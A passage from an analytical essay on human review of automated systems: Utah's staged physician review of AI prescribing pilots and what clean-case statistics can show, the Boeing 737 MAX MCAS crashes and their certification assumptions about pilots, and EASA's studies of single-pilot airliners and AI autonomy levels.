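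| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients in the original agreement | First 250 requests |
| Review after issue | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Later checks | Weekly sample | 5–10% each month | Samples, and audits after incidents |
| Agreement needed to leave the first stage | 95% | No figure in the original agreement | More than 98% |

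In Nolla's pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, which pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full review. The state can end any of the three pilots at any time. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a doctor whenever they like.

### What a run of clean cases can establish

Suppose that doctors review *n* prescriptions and find no serious error. If the AI makes serious errors at a rate *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

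*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 100 clean cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, and after 500, as high as 0.6%. An AI that makes a serious error in one case in 200 would have a 61% chance of making none in the first 100 cases and an 8% chance of making none in the first 500. Nolla's first stage can expose a bad system, but it is too short to show that a system is very safe.

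The 95% threshold is weaker still, since it allows five disagreements in 100 cases. If all five were real mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 10%. The rule about hard stops allows no misses, but only patients who have a hard stop test whether the AI can catch one. If ten of the first 100 people were pregnant or otherwise unsuitable and the AI caught all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients.

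### What the doctors would have noticed

The bound also assumes that the doctors would have noticed every serious error. If they notice only a share *s* of serious errors, the bound rises to roughly 3/(*n·s*).

| Cases reviewed without finding a serious error | Upper bound if doctors notice every error | Upper bound if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
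| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |

Half may be too high, given that the British mammogram readers caught only 39% of the cancers their software had missed. A second doctor helps if the two doctors tend to miss different things, but here both would presumably look at the same photos and the same answers.

Even a perfectly careful doctor would miss some errors, because Doctronic's reviewers judge a renewal on the information the AI has gathered. If the patient forgets to mention a new heart drug and the database doesn't show it, the renewal will look fine to everyone. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to make Doctronic use patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the Medical Licensing Board, later listed better record requirements among the improvements to the pilot.

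### Whether later patients resemble the first

A clean run is evidence only about patients like those already reviewed. Under Doctronic's original plan, with 250 patients and about 190 drugs, doctors would have seen little more than one patient per drug before the AI began issuing renewals without approval. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. This is an improvement because a clean run now gives a bound of 1.2% for each group, though it also requires the company's doctors to review far more cases.

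The new rule counts prescriptions, though, and the same patient can have several. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people return almost immediately for a second or third renewal. Three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than renewals for three patients, because if the AI has misunderstood the patient's kidney disease, it may get all three wrong, and if the patient is healthy, all three are easy.

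The software may change too. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the software has been overcautious and that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The company may be right to do so, but the earlier clean cases would come from a more cautious version and provide little evidence about the borderline patients whom the new version approves.

It is unclear how many renewals doctors will review in the second stage. Doctronic's contract with Utah, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires them to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reports that they will sample 10% of cases. If doctors found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3% under the contract and 3% with the sample.

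### What a weekly sample could miss

Suppose Nolla eventually issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, five of them seriously wrong. A doctor who reviews 50 at random each week has a 77% chance of seeing none of the five. If the doctor reviews 100, the chance is 59%. Even after four weeks of reviewing 100, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the doctor has seen no serious error. By then, 20 patients will have received a seriously wrong prescription.

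Samples are much better at catching a fault that affects many patients. If a software update made 50 of the 1,000 prescriptions wrong, a sample of 100 would include at least one of the wrong ones more than 99% of the time. A weekly sample is a reasonable way to notice that the AI has got worse, as long as somebody also looks for rare, serious errors in another way. Nolla's weekly check-ins could help, because patients may report a bad reaction that no doctor would have predicted from the file.

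### Results from the renewal pilot

The state published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot in May. The percentages imply the following outcomes for every 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only a second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
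| Passed the case to a doctor | This was appropriate | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | This was overcautious | 87 |

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) calls the pilot "very reasonable", citing the finding that at least one of two doctors agreed with 97% of the AI's recommendations. That figure is flattering because the first doctor agreed with 91% and the second reviewed only the remaining 9%, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 91%, and had independently disagreed with 9% of those, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in about 83% of cases.

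How the state counts agreement could determine whether a company advances. An agreement rate of 97% would meet Nolla's threshold but not Legion Health's, and 91% would meet neither.

Utah reports in its slides that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is sensible because doctors often disagree about whether to wait for a blood test. However, Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

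About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. A doctor had to authorise every renewal during this period, so the lack of reported serious incidents doesn't show how safe the AI would be without that check. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them later.

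### Objections from doctors, and the state's reply

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that, without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every refill. That is reassuring about the current stage, but it doesn't address the board's worry about the later stages, when doctors will review fewer refills. The state has since formed a working group with the board, whose members were also involved in preparing Nolla's pilot.

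Doctors have a professional interest in keeping this work, though that doesn't make the board wrong. The companies and the state make the serious counterargument that many patients wait a long time for care or go without it. Doctronic says in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. If so, it is fair to compare the AI's renewals with a doctor's hurried renewal, or with no medicine at all. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's medical adviser, would rather have dermatologists treat melanoma than basic acne.

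TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises other concerns from independent researchers. Michelle Mello of Stanford says the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted system without facing the original scrutiny. Her warning seems well founded, because Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, Doctronic wants to add drugs, and the state's slides mention about 40 new proposals. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants a common licensing framework for AI that does clinicians' work.

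### The doctor's name on the prescription

Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the last stage, when that doctor usually won't have looked at it. As with the signatures on insurers' denials, patients can't tell from the name whether the doctor reviewed the decision.

The state says that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", but under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division will not enforce several rules, including some on unprofessional conduct, against a doctor who merely serves as the named prescriber and relies on the AI. An injured patient can still sue. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service, and the state requires companies to carry insurance or show they can cover the cost themselves. The company's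 liability probably protects patients more than having a doctor named as the prescriber.

### Whether stages tell patients more than a signature

Staged review can be much more informative than a permanent sign-off, because a bad system is less likely to pass. Suppose that half of all prescribing AIs make a serious error in one case in 1,000, and the other half in one case in 100. If an AI gets through 100 carefully reviewed cases without a serious error, the probability that it is the safer kind rises from 50% to 71%. After 500 such cases, it is about 99%. By comparison, the bank's sentence about staff review raised the loan applicant's estimate only to 53%.

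The stages work only if the doctors review carefully. If they approve everything, both kinds of AI will pass, and the state will learn no more from the stages than from a signature. The state must also be willing to hold a company back. Doctronic was still in the first stage in August, seven months after launch, which is some sign that it is.

Outsiders could judge for themselves if the state published:

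- the number of cases reviewed in each stage, for each group of drugs and each version of the software
- the first doctor's verdicts, before any second review
- what later happened to patients, including those the AI turned away
- how long the doctors spent on each case, and how many deliberately planted errors they caught

Doctronic already has to send the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals and agreement with doctors, so much of this should be easy to publish. The planted errors would need a new test, but it would take little work. Fadul says Nolla tried its AI on more than 10,000 cases before launch. The state could take 20 of them, change each so that the recommended cream was plainly unsuitable, and mix them in with the cases of the first 100 real patients without telling the doctors which ones had been changed.

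## The Boeing 737 MAX: relying on pilots to override a faulty system

Pilots may have only seconds to correct an automatic system that is pushing their aircraft towards the ground, whereas a doctor who doubts one of Utah's AI prescriptions can look something up before deciding. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, a system called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

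The crashes are relevant to human review of AI because Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certified the aircraft, counted on pilots to correct MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), and therefore accepted a less reliable system than they otherwise would have. They aren't evidence about how AI fails, because MCAS was flight software that followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

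### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on Lion Air 610 by Indonesia's safety committee, KNKT, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like the previous model for pilots to switch to it without simulator training.

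A sensor on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail:

1. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and the sensor showed an angle above a set threshold, MCAS began tilting the stabiliser.
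2. It could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, which took nine or ten seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels.
4. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

A faulty sensor can keep showing a high angle whatever the aircraft does, so the cycle could continue for the rest of the flight. Using the switches allowed MCAS to start again, so a pilot who corrected too little each time could end up worse off than one who never touched them. For example, if a pilot reversed only 1° after each activation, the stabiliser would move to 2.5° nose-down, back to 1.5°, down to 4°, back to 3°, and then to its limit of 4.2° on the third activation.

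Boeing had first limited MCAS to 0.6°, but raised the limit when flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more at low speeds. It briefed the FAA's flight-test staff but didn't update the main safety assessment, so KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

One faulty sensor was enough to cause all this. The aircraft had two sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side.

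### How pilots entered the safety calculation

Boeing could use a single sensor because it classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, one that might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. A major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure, the next category up, is allowed only once in ten million hours, which generally means using two sensors. That category also requires a more rigorous analysis of possible failures.

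The "major" rating depended on what pilots would do. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US accident investigation agency, lists four assumptions that Boeing based on FAA guidance: pilots would readily recognise the fault, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately use the trim to relieve any heavy force on the controls, and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. KNKT adds that Boeing expected pilots to respond within three seconds.

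If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected pilots to treat it as a "runaway stabiliser". They would hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, and flip two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They would then adjust the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel beside their seats.

Boeing tested pilots' response in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots felt the nose drop and the column get heavier, but did not get the false warnings that a bad sensor also produces. KNKT found that these tests covered only the original 0.6° of movement. Boeing's staff had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each activation before the next. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in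 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds, although its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in simulators.

KNKT points out that the required probability analysis leaves out human error, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to contain a failure. In effect, the analysis treats pilots as perfect. Boeing had recorded 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off in about 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one per ten million hours. Faulty angle-of-attack sensors caused most of them. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion hours. By a rough calculation, pilots would have had to control about 99 in every 100 activations to meet that standard, assuming that every one they failed to control caused a crash.

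They also had to do this without knowing that MCAS existed. In March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving it out of the pilots' manual and the training on differences from the earlier model, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures would deal with any fault.

### Lion Air: one crew found the switches

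The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, a different crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft. An engineer in Denpasar had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, but the replacement read about 21° too high. Just after take-off, the captain's control column started to shake, which is a stall warning, and the captain's instruments showed a different speed and altitude from the first officer's.

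The captain compared the displays, worked out which one was wrong, and handed control to the first officer, who found the column too heavy to hold. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, noticed that the aircraft was diving, which is relevant to plans for flying with fewer pilots. The captain eventually noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and used the cutout switches to cut power to its motor. The problem returned when the captain restored power, so the captain cut it again for the rest of the flight, and the crew flew on to Jakarta using the hand wheel.

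This flight is the best evidence for Boeing's assumptions, because pilots who had never heard of MCAS stopped it with an existing procedure. They began pulling back on the column within two or three seconds, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to understand the problem and reach for the switches.

After landing, the captain reported the disagreement between the instruments but not the stall warning or the use of the cutout switches. The next crew took over on 29 October without knowing about either. Soon after take-off, they faced the same shaking column and conflicting displays. The first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist while air traffic controllers, who did not know it was an emergency, gave the crew eight heading changes.

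MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight. At first, the captain kept control of the aircraft by trimming the nose back up after each activation, but he did not tell the first officer how often he had to do this. When the first officer took over, he did not trim enough. The force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds (47 kilograms), above the regulatory maximum of 75 pounds (34 kilograms) for short periods. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

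KNKT describes several reasons why this crew may not have recognised a runaway stabiliser. The procedure is for continuous movement, but the stabiliser stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and started again five seconds after they finished. The noise of the shaking column could have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but because of a development error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air's did not have.

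Boeing had also removed a safeguard that matched pilots' instincts. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts an electric command to push the nose down, but Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was operating, so pulling back did not stop the system, however quickly the pilots did it.

### Ethiopian Airlines: the switches were not enough

Within ten days of the crash, Boeing and the FAA told operators what pilots might experience if a sensor failed in this way. In its directive, the FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. If missing information had been the only problem, this guidance should have made a second crash much less likely.

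On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, while the right one showed about 15°. The captain's control column began to shake, and the cockpit displays showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. After the crew raised the flaps and the autopilot disconnected, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain only partly corrected the movement before MCAS activated again.

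According to the cockpit transcript in the Ethiopian investigators' final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the first officer suggested the cutout switches about 13 seconds after the second MCAS activation began, and the captain agreed. They had found the right procedure in under a minute, far faster than the Lion Air crew who survived, and the next MCAS command did not move the stabiliser.

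However, the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The pilots had to pull hard on the column to keep the nose up, and could relieve the force only by turning the trim wheel by hand. More than a minute later, the first officer tried to turn it and said within seconds that it wasn't working.

The wheel was probably too heavy to turn. The engines had stayed at take-off thrust, and an overspeed warning had already sounded. The force of the air on the tail rises with roughly the square of the speed, so flying 40% faster about doubles it. The cutout switches had worked as designed, but the pilots seem to have been too weak to complete the procedure against that force.

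About half a minute before impact, the flight data showed two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. MCAS activated five seconds later. The pilots pulled with up to 110 pounds (50 kilograms) of force, but the aircraft went into a steep dive and hit a field, killing all 157 people on board.

### How much the crews and mechanics contributed

The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause of the second crash. Their American and French counterparts did not dispute Boeing's role but considered pilot error a critical contributing factor too, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). NTSB (2023) complained that the Ethiopian report had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports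 that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played a greater part than the design.

This criticism has good grounds. The pilots left the thrust at its take-off setting, which made the aircraft harder to control, and did not trim the nose up far enough before using the cutout switches. They then turned the switches back on, against the FAA's directive. A crew that avoided these mistakes would have had a better chance of survival.

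KNKT lists nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash. Most concern the design of MCAS, its certification and the information available to pilots, but the list also includes a repair shop's miscalibration of the replacement sensor. KNKT could not establish that the engineer in Denpasar had tested the sensor properly after fitting it, because the photographs he supplied as proof did not show the accident aircraft. KNKT also criticises the previous captain's incomplete report and the final crew's communication and handling of the emergency, areas that had already caused concern in their training. Even so, The Phnom Penh Post quoted KNKT's chairman as saying that "everything points back to the manufacturer".

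Investigators in the US House of Representatives also focused on Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main problems they reported: pressure to keep up with Airbus, faulty assumptions about the aircraft's design and performance, concealment, conflicts of interest in certification, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

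The pilots' mistakes don't justify Boeing's assumptions. The rules required that pilots be able to counter such a failure without exceptional skill or strength, so Boeing had to design for an ordinary crew that might not be at its best. The fact that excellent pilots might have coped is a weak defence. Trained crews at two airlines made serious mistakes when several alarms went off at once, which is evidence that the override was too difficult.

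Crootof and colleagues' test for when it is fair to blame a reviewer also applies here. The Lion Air crew could switch MCAS off but lacked the information to know that they should. The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew more and used the switches, but had very little time to restore the trim before the controls became unmanageable. The mechanics, who were not under the same pressure, have less of an excuse. Still, Boeing could have anticipated that a sensor might fail, through bad maintenance or otherwise.

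### The redesign

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. KNKT describes the changes that Boeing then made to MCAS:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Used one sensor | Compares two, and stays off if they differ by 5.5° or more |
| Repetition | Could start again after each use of the trim switches | Activates once each time the angle gets too high |
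| Strength | Repeated activations could overpower the pilots | Never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the column |

On all three flights, the two sensors' readings differed by about 20° or more, so the new software would have kept MCAS off. The crews would still have faced a shaking control column and conflicting instruments, but MCAS would not also have been pushing the nose down.

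Software that compares two sensors can detect that they disagree but not which is right, so it has to disable the function that relies on them. This is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, but it would be dangerous for a system that has to keep working. The comparison also fails if both sensors are wrong in the same way, for instance because the same workshop miscalibrated them. The other two changes would still protect the aircraft in that case, because MCAS would activate only once and the pilots could overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

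Boeing also made the sensor disagreement alert work on every MAX and put MCAS in the pilots' manuals. It had planned to rely on computer-based lessons for the extra training, but the FAA also required simulator sessions when it let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. Training alone would have been a weak remedy, since the Ethiopian pilots had used the right switches and still couldn't turn the trim wheel.

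The two crashes don't show that pilots are poor safeguards in general. Pilots deal with many faults that never make the news, and one crew saved its aircraft from this one. How Boeing and the FAA used their confidence in pilots is more worrying. Their assumption that pilots would cope lowered the hazard rating, and the lower rating permitted the single sensor. Green's worry that human review lets flawed systems through therefore applies unusually directly to the MAX.

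The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm a fault could trigger when predicting how pilots will respond, and that the FAA develop proper methods for checking those predictions. This would be a big improvement, but testing can't easily show that pilots are as reliable as the original design needed them to be. By the same calculation as for Utah's prescriptions, about 300 ordinary crews would have to face the fault in a simulator without a single failure before Boeing could be 95% confident that at least 99 in 100 would cope. The system could instead have compared readings from two sensors, since the aircraft already had a second one.

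## Would passengers accept an airliner with one pilot?

On both 737 MAX flights, a faulty system overwhelmed a crew of two. Aircraft manufacturers nevertheless want regulators to let a pilot fly a large airliner alone for part of the journey, and perhaps one day for all of it. They argue that cockpit automation, with some additions, can make up for the missing pilot.

### The two proposals

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied two ways of relaxing these rules. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would take off and land together, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole way, with help from automation and perhaps from staff on the ground.

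The first proposal would extend current rest practices by letting one pilot fly alone for two to two and a half hours, with no second pilot awake. Pilots may already take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes while the other pilot flies. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two remain at the controls.

### What the second pilot does

One of an airliner's two pilots flies while the other monitors, talks to air traffic controllers and reads out checklists. They also check each other's decisions, as well as the autopilot. If one collapses, the other can land the aircraft.

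Sudden, complete incapacity is rare. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, put the probability for pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, presumably per flying hour. If 1,000 long-haul flights a day each included two solo periods of two and a half hours, pilots would fly alone for about 1.8 million hours a year. At the report's rate, about two pilots a year would become suddenly and completely incapacitated while flying alone.

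Drowsiness is much more common. In a survey of some 7,200 pilots by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, more than three-quarters reported "microsleeps", according to Daleo (2026), in *Survey*. This supports the case for a second pilot, but it also shows that the two pilots now required aren't always both alert. Suppose each pilot is accidentally asleep 1% of the time. If their lapses are unrelated, both are asleep 0.01% of the time, a hundredth of the figure for a pilot alone. But two people who have worked the same night will tend to get drowsy together, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

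### What happened in the simulators

EASA commissioned Rutten and colleagues' report from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then went through events that can happen on a flight, from a fuel leak to a hijacking, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep.

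In the first experiment, pilots flying an Airbus A320 simulator alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower. They were also bored, and 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. When an engine caught fire after an interrupted solo period, crews handled it as well as crews who had not been interrupted. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so this is weak evidence of how crews would handle an emergency that wakes the resting pilot.

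The second experiment, in an A350 simulator, tested system failures and a passenger's medical emergency. Pilots who woke their colleague early had less to do than those who waited. One pilot, working alone, picked the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together. Cross-checking is meant to catch this kind of error, though one case can't show how often it would happen.

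People can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking, so waking the second pilot does not immediately restore a crew of two. The proposed procedure therefore kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. Most participants found this hard to follow, especially if the woken pilot was the captain. Real emergencies may also leave no time to wait. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before they can no longer act usefully.

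Toilet breaks are a less dramatic problem but may be harder to solve. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little more than two hours on average between visits to the toilet. The longest solo periods last longer than that, so many pilots would have to wait or wake a colleague.

### The verdict, and what regulators did next

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main concerns were detecting incapacity, cross-checking and the effects of waking up. A pilot notices a colleague's subtle incapacity after about 90 seconds on average, and the researchers found no instrument that could detect all forms of incapacity as well as a human can. Cargo flights have no cabin crew to check on the pilot, and on passenger flights, if cabin crew checked every 15 minutes, a pilot's collapse would go unnoticed for seven and a half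 minutes on average.

This conclusion is weaker than a finding that one pilot is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to add, so nobody could test whether those systems would close the gaps. That limits the study, but it does little to support the manufacturers' case, since they are asking for the rule change and have the missing information.

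AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) has a somewhat stronger headline than the study supports, although EASA did say that single-pilot operations were "not foreseeable in the next decade". Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, thought the agency had changed its position. But AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) points out that EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first.

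EASA now concentrates on new technology for cockpits with two pilots, including systems that monitor alertness. It will consider smaller crews only if this technology proves effective with two pilots. This order is sensible for much the same reason as Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions. If an alertness monitor misses a drowsy pilot, a second pilot is still in the cockpit, and the airline learns that the monitor failed. Research on single-pilot operations has so far produced only a first list of hazards, in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025).

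In September 2026 the US regulator, the FAA, withdrew exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, which are much smaller than airliners. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions. A month later it was considering another way to allow such flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). Business jets are a poor guide to airliners, but solo cruising would also depend on conditions that are easy to skip, such as briefings and recovery times.

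### An aircraft that lands itself

In small aircraft, software can already take over from an incapacitated pilot. Garmin's Autoland starts when a passenger presses a button or when the system detects that the pilot may be unable to fly. It selects an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, notifies air traffic control, then lands and stops the aircraft. A pilot who is able to fly can switch it off.

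Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said this was wrong and that the two pilots on board had put on their oxygen masks and chosen to leave the system on.

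The landing shows that the technology works outside tests, though one success is little evidence of how often it would fail. It also shows that detecting incapacity is difficult, because a cabin pressure reading doesn't necessarily reveal the pilots' condition. The false alarm did no harm here, since the pilots could have cancelled it, but failing to detect a pilot's collapse would be much worse.

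Autoland reverses the usual roles in human review, because the machine is there in case the human fails. If a lone pilot collapses, this backup is more useful than any approval step. But it does not correct a conscious pilot who has chosen the wrong airport.

### Helping a pilot choose an airport

Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, studied that decision. An obvious design is an AI assistant that ranks the nearby airports and recommends the best. The pilot then has to work backwards from the recommendation to check it, which adds a task at a busy moment. Pilots Zhang interviewed said they wouldn't trust such a system blindly, but they also didn't want to question it case by case.

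In Zhang's alternative, software supports the decision from the start of the flight. It continuously shows which airports are within reach and flags problems such as a storm on the route or a slippery runway, but does not recommend one airport over another. The pilot keeps a plan in mind and adjusts it, and so has less to work out when something goes wrong.

In a flight simulator experiment, 32 professional pilots each flew three scenarios with one of four versions of the tool. These offered recommendations, continuous hints, both, or just the airport data with no AI. The third scenario was designed so that Hanover airport looked best by the AI's criteria, which did not include the heavy traffic that made it a poor choice.

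Significantly more pilots chose Hanover when they had recommendations than when they had only the plain data. Pilots who had continuous hints, with or without recommendations, chose it less often than those who had only recommendations, but more often than pilots with no AI. Pilots with only recommendations decided no faster than those with continuous hints, because they spent the time saved checking the answer. In another scenario, pilots who had both kinds of help decided faster, since the recommendation confirmed a plan they had already made.

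The size of these effects is uncertain because only about eight pilots used each version. The trap also favoured the version without AI, which gave pilots no incomplete evaluation that could mislead them. A fair test of overall safety would also include cases where the AI notices something the pilot has overlooked. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) adds that pilots tended to slip back into checking the system's answer when an emergency interrupted normal flight, which is when a lone pilot would most need independent judgement.

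Still, the experiment suggests that software could substitute for cross-checking better by questioning a pilot's decision than by supplying one. The pilot could choose an airport first, and the software could then look for reasons against it, as a good colleague would. The researchers found that recommendations were useful when they challenged a pilot's own idea in this way. But no one has yet shown that such a system can replace a second pilot.

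### How much authority EASA would give an AI

EASA grades AI by how much authority it takes from the human. The table follows EASA's March 2024 guidance and adds Level 0 from EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Every decision |
| 1A and 1B | Adds to what a person can perceive (1A) or helps them choose what to do (1B) | Every decision and every action |
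| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks to help the person reach their own goal | Full oversight, override at any time, and accountability |
| 2B | Works jointly with the person and can reallocate tasks as the situation changes | Full oversight, override at any time, and accountability |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Remote monitoring, with a power to safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | No part in the operation |

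Zhang's tools would be at Level 1, because the pilot chooses the airport and flies there. Autoland would resemble Level 3 when the pilot is unconscious, if EASA graded it on this scale. A Level 2 system depends on a person who can override it at any time, but an airliner with one pilot must also cope when that pilot can't. It would therefore need a system with Level 3 authority in reserve, even if the pilot normally made all the decisions.

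The 2024 guidance did not cover Level 3. Under it, EASA would also initially refuse machine learning in components that need either of the two highest levels of design assurance, which are for the most safety-critical functions. An AI that had to save the aircraft after its only pilot collapsed would presumably need one of those levels.

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, with a proposal that covers Levels 1 and 2 (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). The proposal sets general standards for testing AI, ethics and the human's role. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet responded, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. Separately, EASA (2026) published draft guidance in June that explores Level 3, including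 flights on which the human is remote or absent.

EASA's conference paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. That question would have been useful in assessing Boeing's assumptions about MCAS.

### Who wants fewer pilots

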